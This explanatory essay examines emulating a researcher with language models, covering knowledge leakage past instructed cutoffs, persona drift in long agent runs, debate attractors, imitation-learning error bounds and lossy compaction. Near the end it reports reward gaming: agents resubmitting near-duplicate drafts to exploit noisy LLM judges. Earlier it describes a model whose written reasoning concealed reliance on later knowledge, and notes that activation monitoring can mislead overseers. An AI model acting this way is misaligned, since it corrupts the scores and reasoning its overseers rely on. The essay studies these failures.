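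| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The newer models did better, but even Gemini answered more than a third of the questions it should have declined. The multiple-choice format may make this worse by showing the model the correct fact.

### Why instructions don't remove knowledge

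During training, a model stores what it reads in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A prompt does not change the weights. If a user tells a model that the year is 2018, it becomes less likely to mention 2020, but it still chooses every word using weights that text from 2020 helped to set. It can therefore avoid stating a fact and still lean toward the option the fact supports.

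*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models could act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. When told to do so, the models switched to the older answer on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer without being mentioned in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

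Two models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions, with success rates from 48% to 72%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes another prompting method that reduces leakage, but warns that the method cannot guarantee forgetting. Most research questions are indirect. People ask Roe's emulation which experiment to run, not whether a certain 2026 result exists, and the result influences the answer.

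Forecasting questions can measure that influence. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions about events and told them to use only information available before 2023. Some of the outcomes were in the models' training data. The models forecast those outcomes far more accurately than the others, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitical ones, perhaps because famous events appear so often in training data. If so, the emulation would have the most trouble ignoring the best-known results in Roe's field.

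Reading the model's reasoning did not expose the leak. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning written under the instruction contained no reference to later information, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. When Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by 2024, it suggested a starting estimate of 10% to 20% from past conflicts, then answered 4%. No ceasefire came. One forecast proves little because it could be luck, but an emulation could similarly give Roe's reasons for rejecting a project while relying on a paper she has never read.

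The same thing happens with matters of taste. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of an obscure product or organisation. In 96 questions to each of two models, the respondents never claimed to know it. But on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on average, than invented items with similar names. All five models tested showed this effect, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points. Real brands with a bad record also scored 0.63 points above invented ones, which suggests that familiarity leaks into the ratings as well as facts.

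The study has no human ratings for comparison, and its invented names were imperfect matches. It also covers products and organisations, not researchers. No published test seems to measure how much a researcher's reputation affects an emulation, but Lee and colleagues' method would adapt well. A tester could run Roe's emulation once with her name on the papers and once with an invented name, then compare the answers. The model might still recognise her from her writing, so a small difference would not rule out an effect from her reputation.

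Knowledge in the prompt is easier to deal with. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a character could not hear or understand something the model could read. Across 11 openly available models, the characters used speech they could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Facts hidden from the characters also changed where they chose to search. Five of six commercial models rarely leaked hidden information, though changing the prompt's format raised leakage in one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0 to 21 points.

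Giving the model only what the character could perceive stopped the leak. A developer can likewise filter the papers and search results that reach Roe's emulation, but cannot filter the knowledge already in the model's weights.

### Models that never read the later text

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether it could make a model write like someone from 1905 to 1914. Prompting GPT-4o with passages from the period did not work, and twenty examples were no better than one. A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages produced text that a program trained to date prose misdated to the period.

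In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on passages about subjects that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri. Expert readers then saw one real passage beside three written by models and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time, and GPT-4o's 10% of the time. Up to 20% of some models' outputs included remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no one in 1914 would have written.

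The alternative is to train a model from scratch only on text written up to a chosen date. Underwood and colleagues built a small one, GPT-1914, and others have followed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) list several, and *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes a set of Polish models of this kind.

| Model | Billions of weights | Latest training text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 0.77 | 1914 |
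| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 | 1913 to 1946, depending on version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 | 1930 |

A date limit can let in later ideas if texts are misdated or if an old book includes a later preface. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, cautions that testing a collection with the same rules used to clean it shows only that the rules were applied, not that the collection is clean.

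Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made the newest comparison of these models with ordinary ones using *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. The hardest call for a short passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced. For one group of these questions, Talkie-1930 assigned the highest probability to an authentic answer, out of several given, 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same size trained on web text.

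The results reversed when models had to write the passages themselves. The chat version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. These scores show that models with a clean cutoff are currently too weak to do much for an emulated researcher. We can't conclude that later knowledge helps, because GPT-5.6 is much more capable in general.

The stronger models instead overused features that readers associate with old prose, giving characters too many thees and thous and making women exaggeratedly pious. They wrote the period as later readers picture it, which is the reputation leak applied to a whole century.

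For a living researcher like Roe, the most relevant models are the yearly versions of ChronoGPT, each trained on text up to a given year from 1999 to 2024 so that financial forecasts wouldn't use later information. A version from the year of Roe's last paper could not contain later results. But it could still contain psychology and what her critics had written by then, whether or not Roe knew it, because the cutoff excludes only later text.

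### Is a leak a fault?

A purist wants the emulation to have the same gaps in knowledge as Roe, because they help shape her judgment. Perhaps she insists on tiny experiments partly because she never learned the statistics that large, noisy ones require. An emulation that knows the statistics lacks that reason, so it may drop her preference, or keep it as a mannerism and apply it where she would not.

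Someone who wants to use the research may reasonably find it perverse to withhold from the emulation what the original never knew. The real Roe would spend a week reading before she committed two years to a project, and nobody would hire her on the condition that she ignore last month's results. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the first convincing historical models may be ones that reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than ones kept ignorant of the present. Bai and colleagues leave it open whether a dead character should answer questions about later events.

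Much of this dispute disappears once the user says which question they are asking. If it is "What would she do?", the emulation should know only what Roe knows now, and any leak is an error. If it is "What would she do if she knew this?", the emulation can use the knowledge but must still judge it as she would. The purist's argument is strongest in Carlsmith's case of work that nobody can check. People trust Bob there because they have seen how he judges things, but they have not seen how he would judge with a second education.

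If Roe is available, a tester can gather evidence on the second question by putting the new knowledge in a two-page note and comparing how Roe and her emulation revise their answers after reading it, as with an unexpected result. Some of Roe's colleagues should also read the note, as a baseline for the field. Stating the knowledge openly is also safer than asking the emulation what it relied on, since Lee and colleagues' respondents denied knowing the items that their ratings favoured.

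If the original is dead, the record may show how they reacted to earlier surprises, for instance in a letter written the week a rival's result appeared. But no record can settle what they would have done if they had always known something. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens mention a 1913 description of a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, written before anyone had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. If told that the moon has no air, the writer would presumably have corrected the colours. The record can't show what the same writer would have written after growing up with such photographs, because that would have been a different life.

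### Remembering a paper and predicting it

Leaks also make an emulation look better than it is. If a tester gives a model only Roe's earlier papers and asks it to predict her later work, the model may simply describe later papers from its training data.

Take 100 choices that Roe made in the later papers, with the same baseline of 60% and ceiling of 80% as before. An emulation that has learned nothing personal about her, but remembers 30 of the choices and matches 60% of the other 70, gets 72, and the corrected score becomes:

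(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

The emulation appears to have captured more than half of what is personal to Roe. Comparing it with the same model given no papers may not reveal the problem, because Roe's earlier papers could prompt the model to recall the later ones. The gain would then look like something the model had learned from her record.

A tester can check for memorised text by hiding names that no one could guess and asking the model to fill them in. *Chronologic* did this with passages from 16 of its books, and the four models it tested got none right in 240 attempts. The same test would work with the name of an invented dataset in Roe's later papers. But a model that has read three blog posts about a paper may know its main idea without knowing any of its wording.

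Another check is to compare a model whose training ended before the paper came out with one whose training ended after. Li and colleagues did this with forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on later text, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21).

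This requires knowing when training ended, which can be hard to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial cutoffs, since developers add knowledge at different stages, and that published cutoff dates can be wrong by months or years. A paper that appeared a month after the stated cutoff is therefore a poor test. Roe's unpublished choices are safer, provided she has not discussed them online.

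## Does the persona hold over a long autonomous run?

A model's extra knowledge can affect the emulation's first answer, but other faults may appear only after hours of reading logs, running code and exchanging messages with other agents. Persona drift is a change in the character a model displays as a run grows longer. Researchers use the term for changes in two opposite directions.

A model can drift from the character its developer trained. For example, an assistant that normally denies having preferences might name a favourite programming language late in a long session. A model can also drift from a user-assigned character back toward the developer's default, as the insider-trading broker did in Lu and colleagues' case study.

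Both shifts could happen to Roe's emulation, because it is an assigned character on top of a trained one. Neither would necessarily bring it closer to her.

### Questions for a copy of the session

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift from the trained assistant persona in real working sessions. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most were software projects, but eight involved research or writing manuscripts. The longest session had 2,484 user turns, and 42 sessions included at least one compaction.

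Interrupting an agent to ask about its persona could change how it works afterwards, so the experimenters copied the session's context at a chosen point, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. In most tests the model read about 30,000 characters of the session, and a check with complete histories showed the same pattern.

They wrote 25 questions but based their main results on five about coding, such as which programming language is the model's favourite and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without being told which context had produced it. For example, an answer that disclaimed any preference scored 3, while one that chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scored 0.

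A long context can make a model worse whatever it contains. To allow for this, the researchers asked the same model the same questions after filler, which was meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. They then calculated a drift gap:

Δ = (1/|P|) × Σ (J_filler − J_session)

P is the set of questions. J_filler and J_session are the model's scores on the same question after filler and after the real session. A positive gap means the real session made the model less like its usual assistant.

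For the main comparison, Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They measured 22 of the models at 12 points in the session and the remaining one at only one point. Seventeen of the 23 lost at least 0.30 points. The table shows some of the range.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
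|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap can be small because the model kept its assistant manner throughout, as Llama 3.3 70B did, or because its score after filler was so low that it had little room to fall, as with Opus 4.1.

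The sessions did not cause general damage to the models. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" also barely changed, with an average gap of 0.09 across six models that drifted on other questions. So a developer who checks Roe's emulation by asking its name would probably miss a change in its preferences.

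### Early drift that compaction does not undo

An agent's drift does not necessarily grow with each hour of work. Ding and colleagues tested four Anthropic models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 and 0.68 at step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift at any point. Across all 57 sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly later.

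Compaction did not reliably remove the drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible.

The content and order of the session hardly mattered either. When Ding and colleagues gave a model an unrelated session, or the real session in shuffled order, the score was within 0.02 points of the score after the real session in its original order. Working logs in general seem to cause the shift. This would fit the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. Coding logs are full of direct technical verdicts, so a model may infer that the speaker is someone who gives verdicts. Ding and colleagues did not test that explanation.

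Roe's emulation would read the same kind of log as soon as it began running experiments. Its answers might become blunter and more opinionated, and because Roe is blunt, a user could easily mistake this for a more faithful emulation. But a coding log contains no information about Roe's opinions, so the new opinions would not come from Roe.

The numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, all 23 models read a transcript that Claude had produced, so some may have been copying Claude's manner, and nobody has measured how each model drifts in its own sessions. Second, the size of the gap depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The judges still agreed on which models drifted more, and a separate analysis that counted features such as hedging phrases and answer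 length, without a judge, found the same broad shift.

Some newer models still have the problem. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested three more models on ten sessions and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. A developer therefore needs to test the model that will run the emulation.

Restarting with an empty context would remove the log, but the emulation would also lose what it had learned. The researchers cut the session at 25 points and had three models choose the agent's next tool call. The models matched the recorded call more closely after reading the real session than after reading an unrelated one of the same length. This gain came mostly from points where the earlier work concerned the same task, so the researchers attribute it to remembered context, not drift. When the researchers counted missing or unreadable calls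 as failures, the gain was smaller and significant for only one of the three models.

### A reminder that gives away the answers

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift with an "anchor", a single exchange of about 78 tokens. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then shows a bare one-line reply to a request for a command. Inserting it once, just before the question, brought almost every model close to the top score.

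To find out why it worked, they compared it with placebos that had the same four-message form but unrelated content, such as a request to convert two kilometres to metres. These are Claude Sonnet 5's average scores across ten sessions.

| Inserted before the question | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
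| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions given twice, no demonstration | 2.99 |

The placebos produced a quarter to half of the anchor's improvement, so any short, orderly exchange seems to partly reset the model's tone. On four tasks with strict output formats, a placebo worked about as well as the anchor. The model passed 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 89.4% with a placebo and 90.2% with the anchor. The anchor also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted.

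The rest of its advantage on the coding questions is less impressive than it looks. The anchor tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, and one of the questions is what kind of code it finds most beautiful. A model can answer that correctly by following the latest instruction, even if the rest of its character has changed.

An anchor for Roe's emulation would have the same weakness. If it reminds the emulation that Roe distrusts averages over large benchmarks, the emulation will probably express that distrust when someone proposes a large benchmark. A tester would have to ask about topics the reminder doesn't mention to see whether it restored her judgment. The published anchor would also be wrong here because it pulls the model toward the assistant, as activation capping does.

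The researchers also pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back along the Assistant Axis. The activations returned toward the assistant's range, but the model's answers became no more assistant-like. A developer who monitors only activations could therefore mistakenly believe that a drifted model had recovered.

### Assigned characters fade toward the default

None of these sessions used an assigned persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models personas and compared them over long dialogues with the same models without a persona. Fidelity to the persona declined as the dialogues went on, and it declined most in dialogues with a goal. The models without a persona followed instructions better at first, but the two sets of replies became more alike as the personas faded.

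An autonomous research run is a conversation with a goal, so this result is a bad sign for Roe's emulation. It also suggests that if the emulation gradually gets better at doing exactly what the user asks, the user may be pleased even though the change might mean the emulation is losing Roe's persona.

Fine-tuning may slow the decline, according to Merrill and Srivastava's *Point of Order* (2025). They transcribed video recordings of public meetings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, then simulated new meetings with language models as the judges, board members or councillors. Some models had only a detailed prompt with a profile of the speaker and sample remarks, while others had also been fine-tuned on the transcripts.

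To measure drift, Merrill and Srivastava trained a separate program to guess which speaker made a remark, and compared its accuracy on the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting. The average absolute change in accuracy was 0.128 for the prompted speakers and 0.080 for the fine-tuned ones. The change was smaller for the fine-tuned speakers in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. The largest losses were in the court simulations, where accuracy fell by 0.448 for one prompted model but rose by 0.127 for its fine-tuned version.

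Fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as a simulated meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that this is because each training example began with earlier dialogue. The start of a meeting, when nobody has spoken yet, is least like those examples.

These results are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. Each model saw only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so no speaker had to maintain a character over a long context. The prompted speakers were also barely recognisable to begin with. The program identified them 11% to 20% of the time on average, while guessing among the six to eight speakers in each dataset would be right 13% to 17% of the time. It identified the fine-tuned speakers 20% to 33% of the time.

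The program also scored wording, which can stay the same when a person changes their mind. Merrill and Srivastava had one measure closer to judgment, which was whether a speaker's vote matched the speaker's earlier statements in the meeting. Fine-tuning lowered that agreement in four of six comparisons, though the estimates are noisy. A fine-tuned emulation of Roe might sound like her for longer without making steadier decisions.

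### When the emulation talks to other models

A research run may include other agents, such as a reviewer or several copies of the emulation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied conversations between models by staging 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model told to support a claim and the other to oppose it. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and tracked where the debates ended up.

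When both sides were copies of the same model, debates on different topics tended to end in a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after attractors, the states a system keeps settling into. The pattern held when they removed the assigned sides and when they repeated some of the debates. They also cite Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to philosophy, then mutual gratitude, and finally exchanges of symbols.

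Different models pulled each other partway toward their own regions. To measure the pull on a model, let a be the point where it ends when debating its copy, b the point where its partner ends when debating its own copy, and m the point where the model ends when the two debate each other:

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means that the model ended where it would have anyway or moved only sideways, and a pull of 1 means that it moved the whole way toward its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. On average, debaters from different models ended 23.6% closer together than they would have after debating copies of themselves. They also moved a good deal in directions unrelated to the partner, which pull doesn't measure.

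Haiku 4.5 was therefore the hardest model to move in debates, but it was among those that drifted most in Ding and colleagues' coding session. Although the two experiments measured different features of the text, the contrast is a reason not to treat resistance to drift as a single quality.

Some debaters' positions shifted as well as their wording. Ko and Geiping had each debater fill in a questionnaire about its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften toward neutral whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a claim came to support it, while Grok held an extreme position throughout. In debates without assigned sides, different models settled at different positions.

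Suppose Roe's emulation begins by opposing the two-year project, then softens over 20 turns of discussion with a reviewer agent. This is faithful to Roe if a good argument persuaded it, since she would give way to one too, but not if it softened simply because the underlying model tends to compromise. Adding more copies of the emulation is unlikely to help, since copies running on the same model would probably share that tendency and converge on the same compromise.

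Some drift between agents has a simpler cause, confusion about who said what. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play an invented person seeking advice and another play the adviser. They looked for echoing, in which one agent starts to mirror the other's language and opinions. They asked the advice-seeker about its concerns, emotions and motivations before each conversation and again at intervals during it. They measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the earlier and later answers, which is near 0 if the answers mean the same thing.

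Agents in such simulations usually receive the conversation as one labelled transcript. Luo and Laban rewrote the labels so that each agent saw its own remarks as its own and everything else as its partner's. They compared the two formats with 50 personas, three conversations per persona, and up to 20 remarks per conversation. The rewritten history reduced drift with all three models, and human checkers found no echoing left. Answers about emotions improved most, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation with GPT-4o-mini. It would be easy to mark which lines in a research log are Roe's decisions and which are tool output or a reviewer's remarks, though the benefit may not be the same for a research agent.

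### Testing a simulated researcher during a run

None of these five studies measures whether a simulated researcher's judgment holds over days of research. Ding and colleagues used long runs, but their agents weren't imitating anyone and the questions were about the model itself. The other four assigned characters or positions in conversations or simulated meetings, and mostly measured how the characters talked.

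Combining the two approaches would give a direct test. Roe would first make 100 yes-or-no choices about projects unrelated to the planned run. The tester would then copy the emulation's session at several points during the run and give each copy the same choices. The projects should be unrelated because the emulation ought to change its mind about deception detection as results come in, and a test on that subject would count this learning as drift.

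The tester should also put the choices to the same model with no persona, to see which way the emulation drifts, if it does. Suppose the emulation initially matches Roe on 70 of 100 choices and the plain assistant on 62. After two days, one run matches Roe on 64 and the assistant on 80, while another matches Roe on 64 and the assistant on 54. The first run has moved toward the assistant, and the second has moved away from both. A reminder about Roe might help either run, but steering a run away from the assistant makes sense only for the first. A six-point drop could be chance, so the tester would need several runs of each kind.

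Two control conditions from the coding study would work here unchanged. In one, a fresh copy of the emulation reads filler text of the same length as the research log before making the choices. In the other, it reads somebody else's research log. If the unrelated log lowers the match with Roe as much as two days of her own project did, reading logs is enough to cause the loss, and a developer could check for the loss before starting a long run.

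## What happens when an emulation works from its own notes?

On a long run, an emulation rereads its own notes and treats them as information about the original, so writing them can change its picture of her. Reading logs can also change how it talks.

On the first morning of the deception detection project, Roe's emulation has to choose between a test of behaviour and a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Her papers don't show which she would choose. The emulation picks the test and notes that Roe would probably start there. At the next compaction, the summary drops the "probably" and lists behavioural tests as her preference. The next day, when the emulation has to decide whether to spend its computing budget on a detector, it finds this preference in its notes and cancels the detector. It records the cancellation as another of Roe's decisions, so the notes now present two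 of the emulation's own choices as evidence of her taste.

The share of the context written by the emulation grows quickly. Suppose the context starts with 30,000 words by Roe and the emulation adds 3,000 words an hour. After 10 hours it has written half of the context, and after 30 hours three-quarters. If compaction then replaces everything with a 5,000-word summary, Roe wrote none of what remains except any quotations.

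The insurers' formula shows how an emulation's predictions go wrong when it counts its own notes as data. Roe has rated no projects of this new kind, so the formula should predict the field's average of 6 out of 10. Suppose the emulation first guesses 4 and repeats that guess in three later notes. If it treats the four entries as ratings by Roe, the formula predicts 5.0. After 36 entries, it predicts 4.2.

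### How copying errors compound

Imitation learning is the study of how to train a system to copy an expert's choices. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the copy to make the expert's choice in each situation the expert met. But one wrong choice can take the copy somewhere the expert never went, where its training is less help and another mistake is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task:

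cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

T is the number of steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. The copy's error rate, ε, is how often it would choose differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. The formula gives an upper limit that holds whether or not the copy can recover from its errors. On some problems, the growth is in fact quadratic.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of where the square comes from. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the copy never recovers, it is off course from step t onward, for a total of T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over every t gives the expected number of steps off course.

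With an error rate of 0.001 a step, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of going off course at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If a run never recovers from an error, the average across all runs is about 368 steps off course. If it always recovers in 5 steps, the average is about 5.

| Steps in the run | Chance of straying at least once | Average steps off course, no recovery | Average steps off course, recovery in 5 steps |
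|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 9,000 | 50 |

Without recovery, lengthening the run from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the damage by 75. After that the growth slows, because a run cannot be off course for more steps than it has. The upper limit of T²ε is of little use at 1,000 steps, because it equals the length of the run.

### Asking the expert about the copy's mistakes

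Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers first train a copy on the expert's demonstrations, then let it act while they record the situations it reaches. The expert labels each situation with the choice they would have made. The developers add these labeled situations to the data, retrain the copy on all the data, and repeat.

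If this works, the extra cost is at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to T. Here ε is the error rate, now measured on the situations that the copies reach during training, and u is the most that a single wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the example above, u is 5, so the bound is about 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5.

DAgger's guarantee holds only if the expert is available and the number of rounds grows roughly with the length of the task. The analysis also assumes a mathematically convenient measure of error, and the error is guaranteed to be small only if some copy in the class being trained can do well on all the collected situations. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one.

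Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The player trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, where the planner had never been. The one trained with DAgger learned to get out because the planner had labelled those moments too.

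Ross and colleagues also tried handwriting recognition, where the copy reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a hint. One method that had been unstable in the Mario game did well here. They attributed this to the fact that little of each input came from the copy's own earlier guesses, and the rest was a fresh image of the next letter. An emulation that has worked from its own summaries for three days is much closer to the opposite case, where nearly all of the input is its own earlier output.

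### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without consulting the expert again, under four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy according to how improbable it found each of the expert's choices. Developers train language models this way.
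- The class of models being trained includes one that behaves exactly like the expert.
- The expert always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The copy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and doesn't learn a separate rule for each.

Under these conditions, the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run depends on how many complete demonstrations it has seen, not on their length. A departure can ruin at most the whole run, so the expected loss grows only in proportion to the run's length. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copies did about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

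Roe doesn't meet the third condition if she would decline the two-year project on nine mornings out of ten. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even if the learner can consult the expert. The number is again proportional to the length if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

Nobody knows whether a language model meets the second condition for any particular researcher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) shows that when the class doesn't include the expert, ordinary next-token prediction falls further behind the best model in the class as sequences get longer. It also gives a more robust version whose shortfall grows roughly in proportion to length, and proves that no objective of the next-token type can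 do better.

A more basic problem for an emulated researcher is that all these results measure data in complete demonstrated runs. Roe's twenty papers report where her projects ended up but few of the thousands of choices she made along the way, and none of the papers is about deception detection. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what the damage depends on than for predicting how large it will be.

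### Can research get back on course?

In the worked example, recovery cuts the loss from 368 steps to 5. Errors of fact do tend to show up in later research. If the emulation notes that a detector catches 90% of the cheating when it actually catches 60%, a later experiment that relies on the figure will probably come out wrong, and a proof that relies on a false lemma tends to fail at some step.

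Experiments don't expose a wrong choice of direction in this way. If the emulation spends a month on behavioural tests when Roe would have turned to detectors, every experiment can run cleanly and give a true result, and nothing in the results will show that she would have done something else.

Wrong directions that are never corrected can waste more steps than factual errors, even when they are much rarer. Suppose the error rate is still 0.001 per step, and nine errors in ten are factual and take 5 steps to fix, while the tenth is a wrong direction that nobody ever corrects. Over 1,000 steps, the factual errors would waste about 4 steps on average and the wrong directions about 48.

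A comment under *can we safely automate alignment research* applies a similar distinction to whole fields. People can eventually judge work on making AI more capable by fairly objective measures such as revenue, and they can recover from a failure and try again. The commenter thinks alignment work has neither advantage.

Two accounts of long automated runs fit this picture, though neither involved an emulation. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Claude making more than 150 attempts to reduce deceptive behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. On a benchmark, the run closed 82% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap.

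Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs in which four to six Claude agents post their findings to a shared leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have spread through the AI safety community, and language models judged the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had decided that the judges' scores were noisy, which one of them called a "lottery", and they kept resubmitting the same text, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

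The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights, and finally supplied a human colleague's draft. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. In a second run of the same task, one agent restarted with a fresh context and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place. This is only one agent, but its behavior suggests that both the accumulated context and the leaderboard kept the others resubmitting.

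A measurable score did not guarantee good work either. In another of Arcadia Impact's runs, the score rose steadily and the human researcher thought the run was going well, while one agent made more than ten near-duplicate submissions to exploit noise in the score. In the most successful run, the agents reached the top score almost immediately, then invented harder tests for themselves and ended with a correct and useful result.

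Reruns tended to reach the same strategies and the same failures. The worked example treats going astray as bad luck, independent in each run, so a developer could run ten copies and notice the one that differs. If all ten make the same wrong turn, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Reading the notes may not help much either, because the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the runs went on. A human reader could easily miss the line that dropped Roe's "probably".

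### What summaries lose

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how one compaction affects an agent's work. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the successful run had left.

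The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when the best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries. The step limit probably explains some of the failures, since a second attempt may need more steps. Shrinking the history to a tenth is also fairly severe.

The results depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored:

| Point of compaction | Web search tasks finished | Coding tasks finished |
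|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

An agent that writes software leaves its progress in the files. Given those files but no history, the agent still finished 71.9% of the coding tasks from the three-quarter mark. In a search, most of what the agent has learned exists only in the context, so losing the context later in the task loses more. The code and data of Roe's emulation would survive compaction in files, but its reasons for thinking that Roe would want a particular experiment might exist only in the context.

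Chen and colleagues also examined the failed runs. The summary had presented an open hypothesis as established in 56.7% of those that stopped too early and 46.0% of those that used up their steps. This is the same error as dropping the "probably" from a note about Roe.

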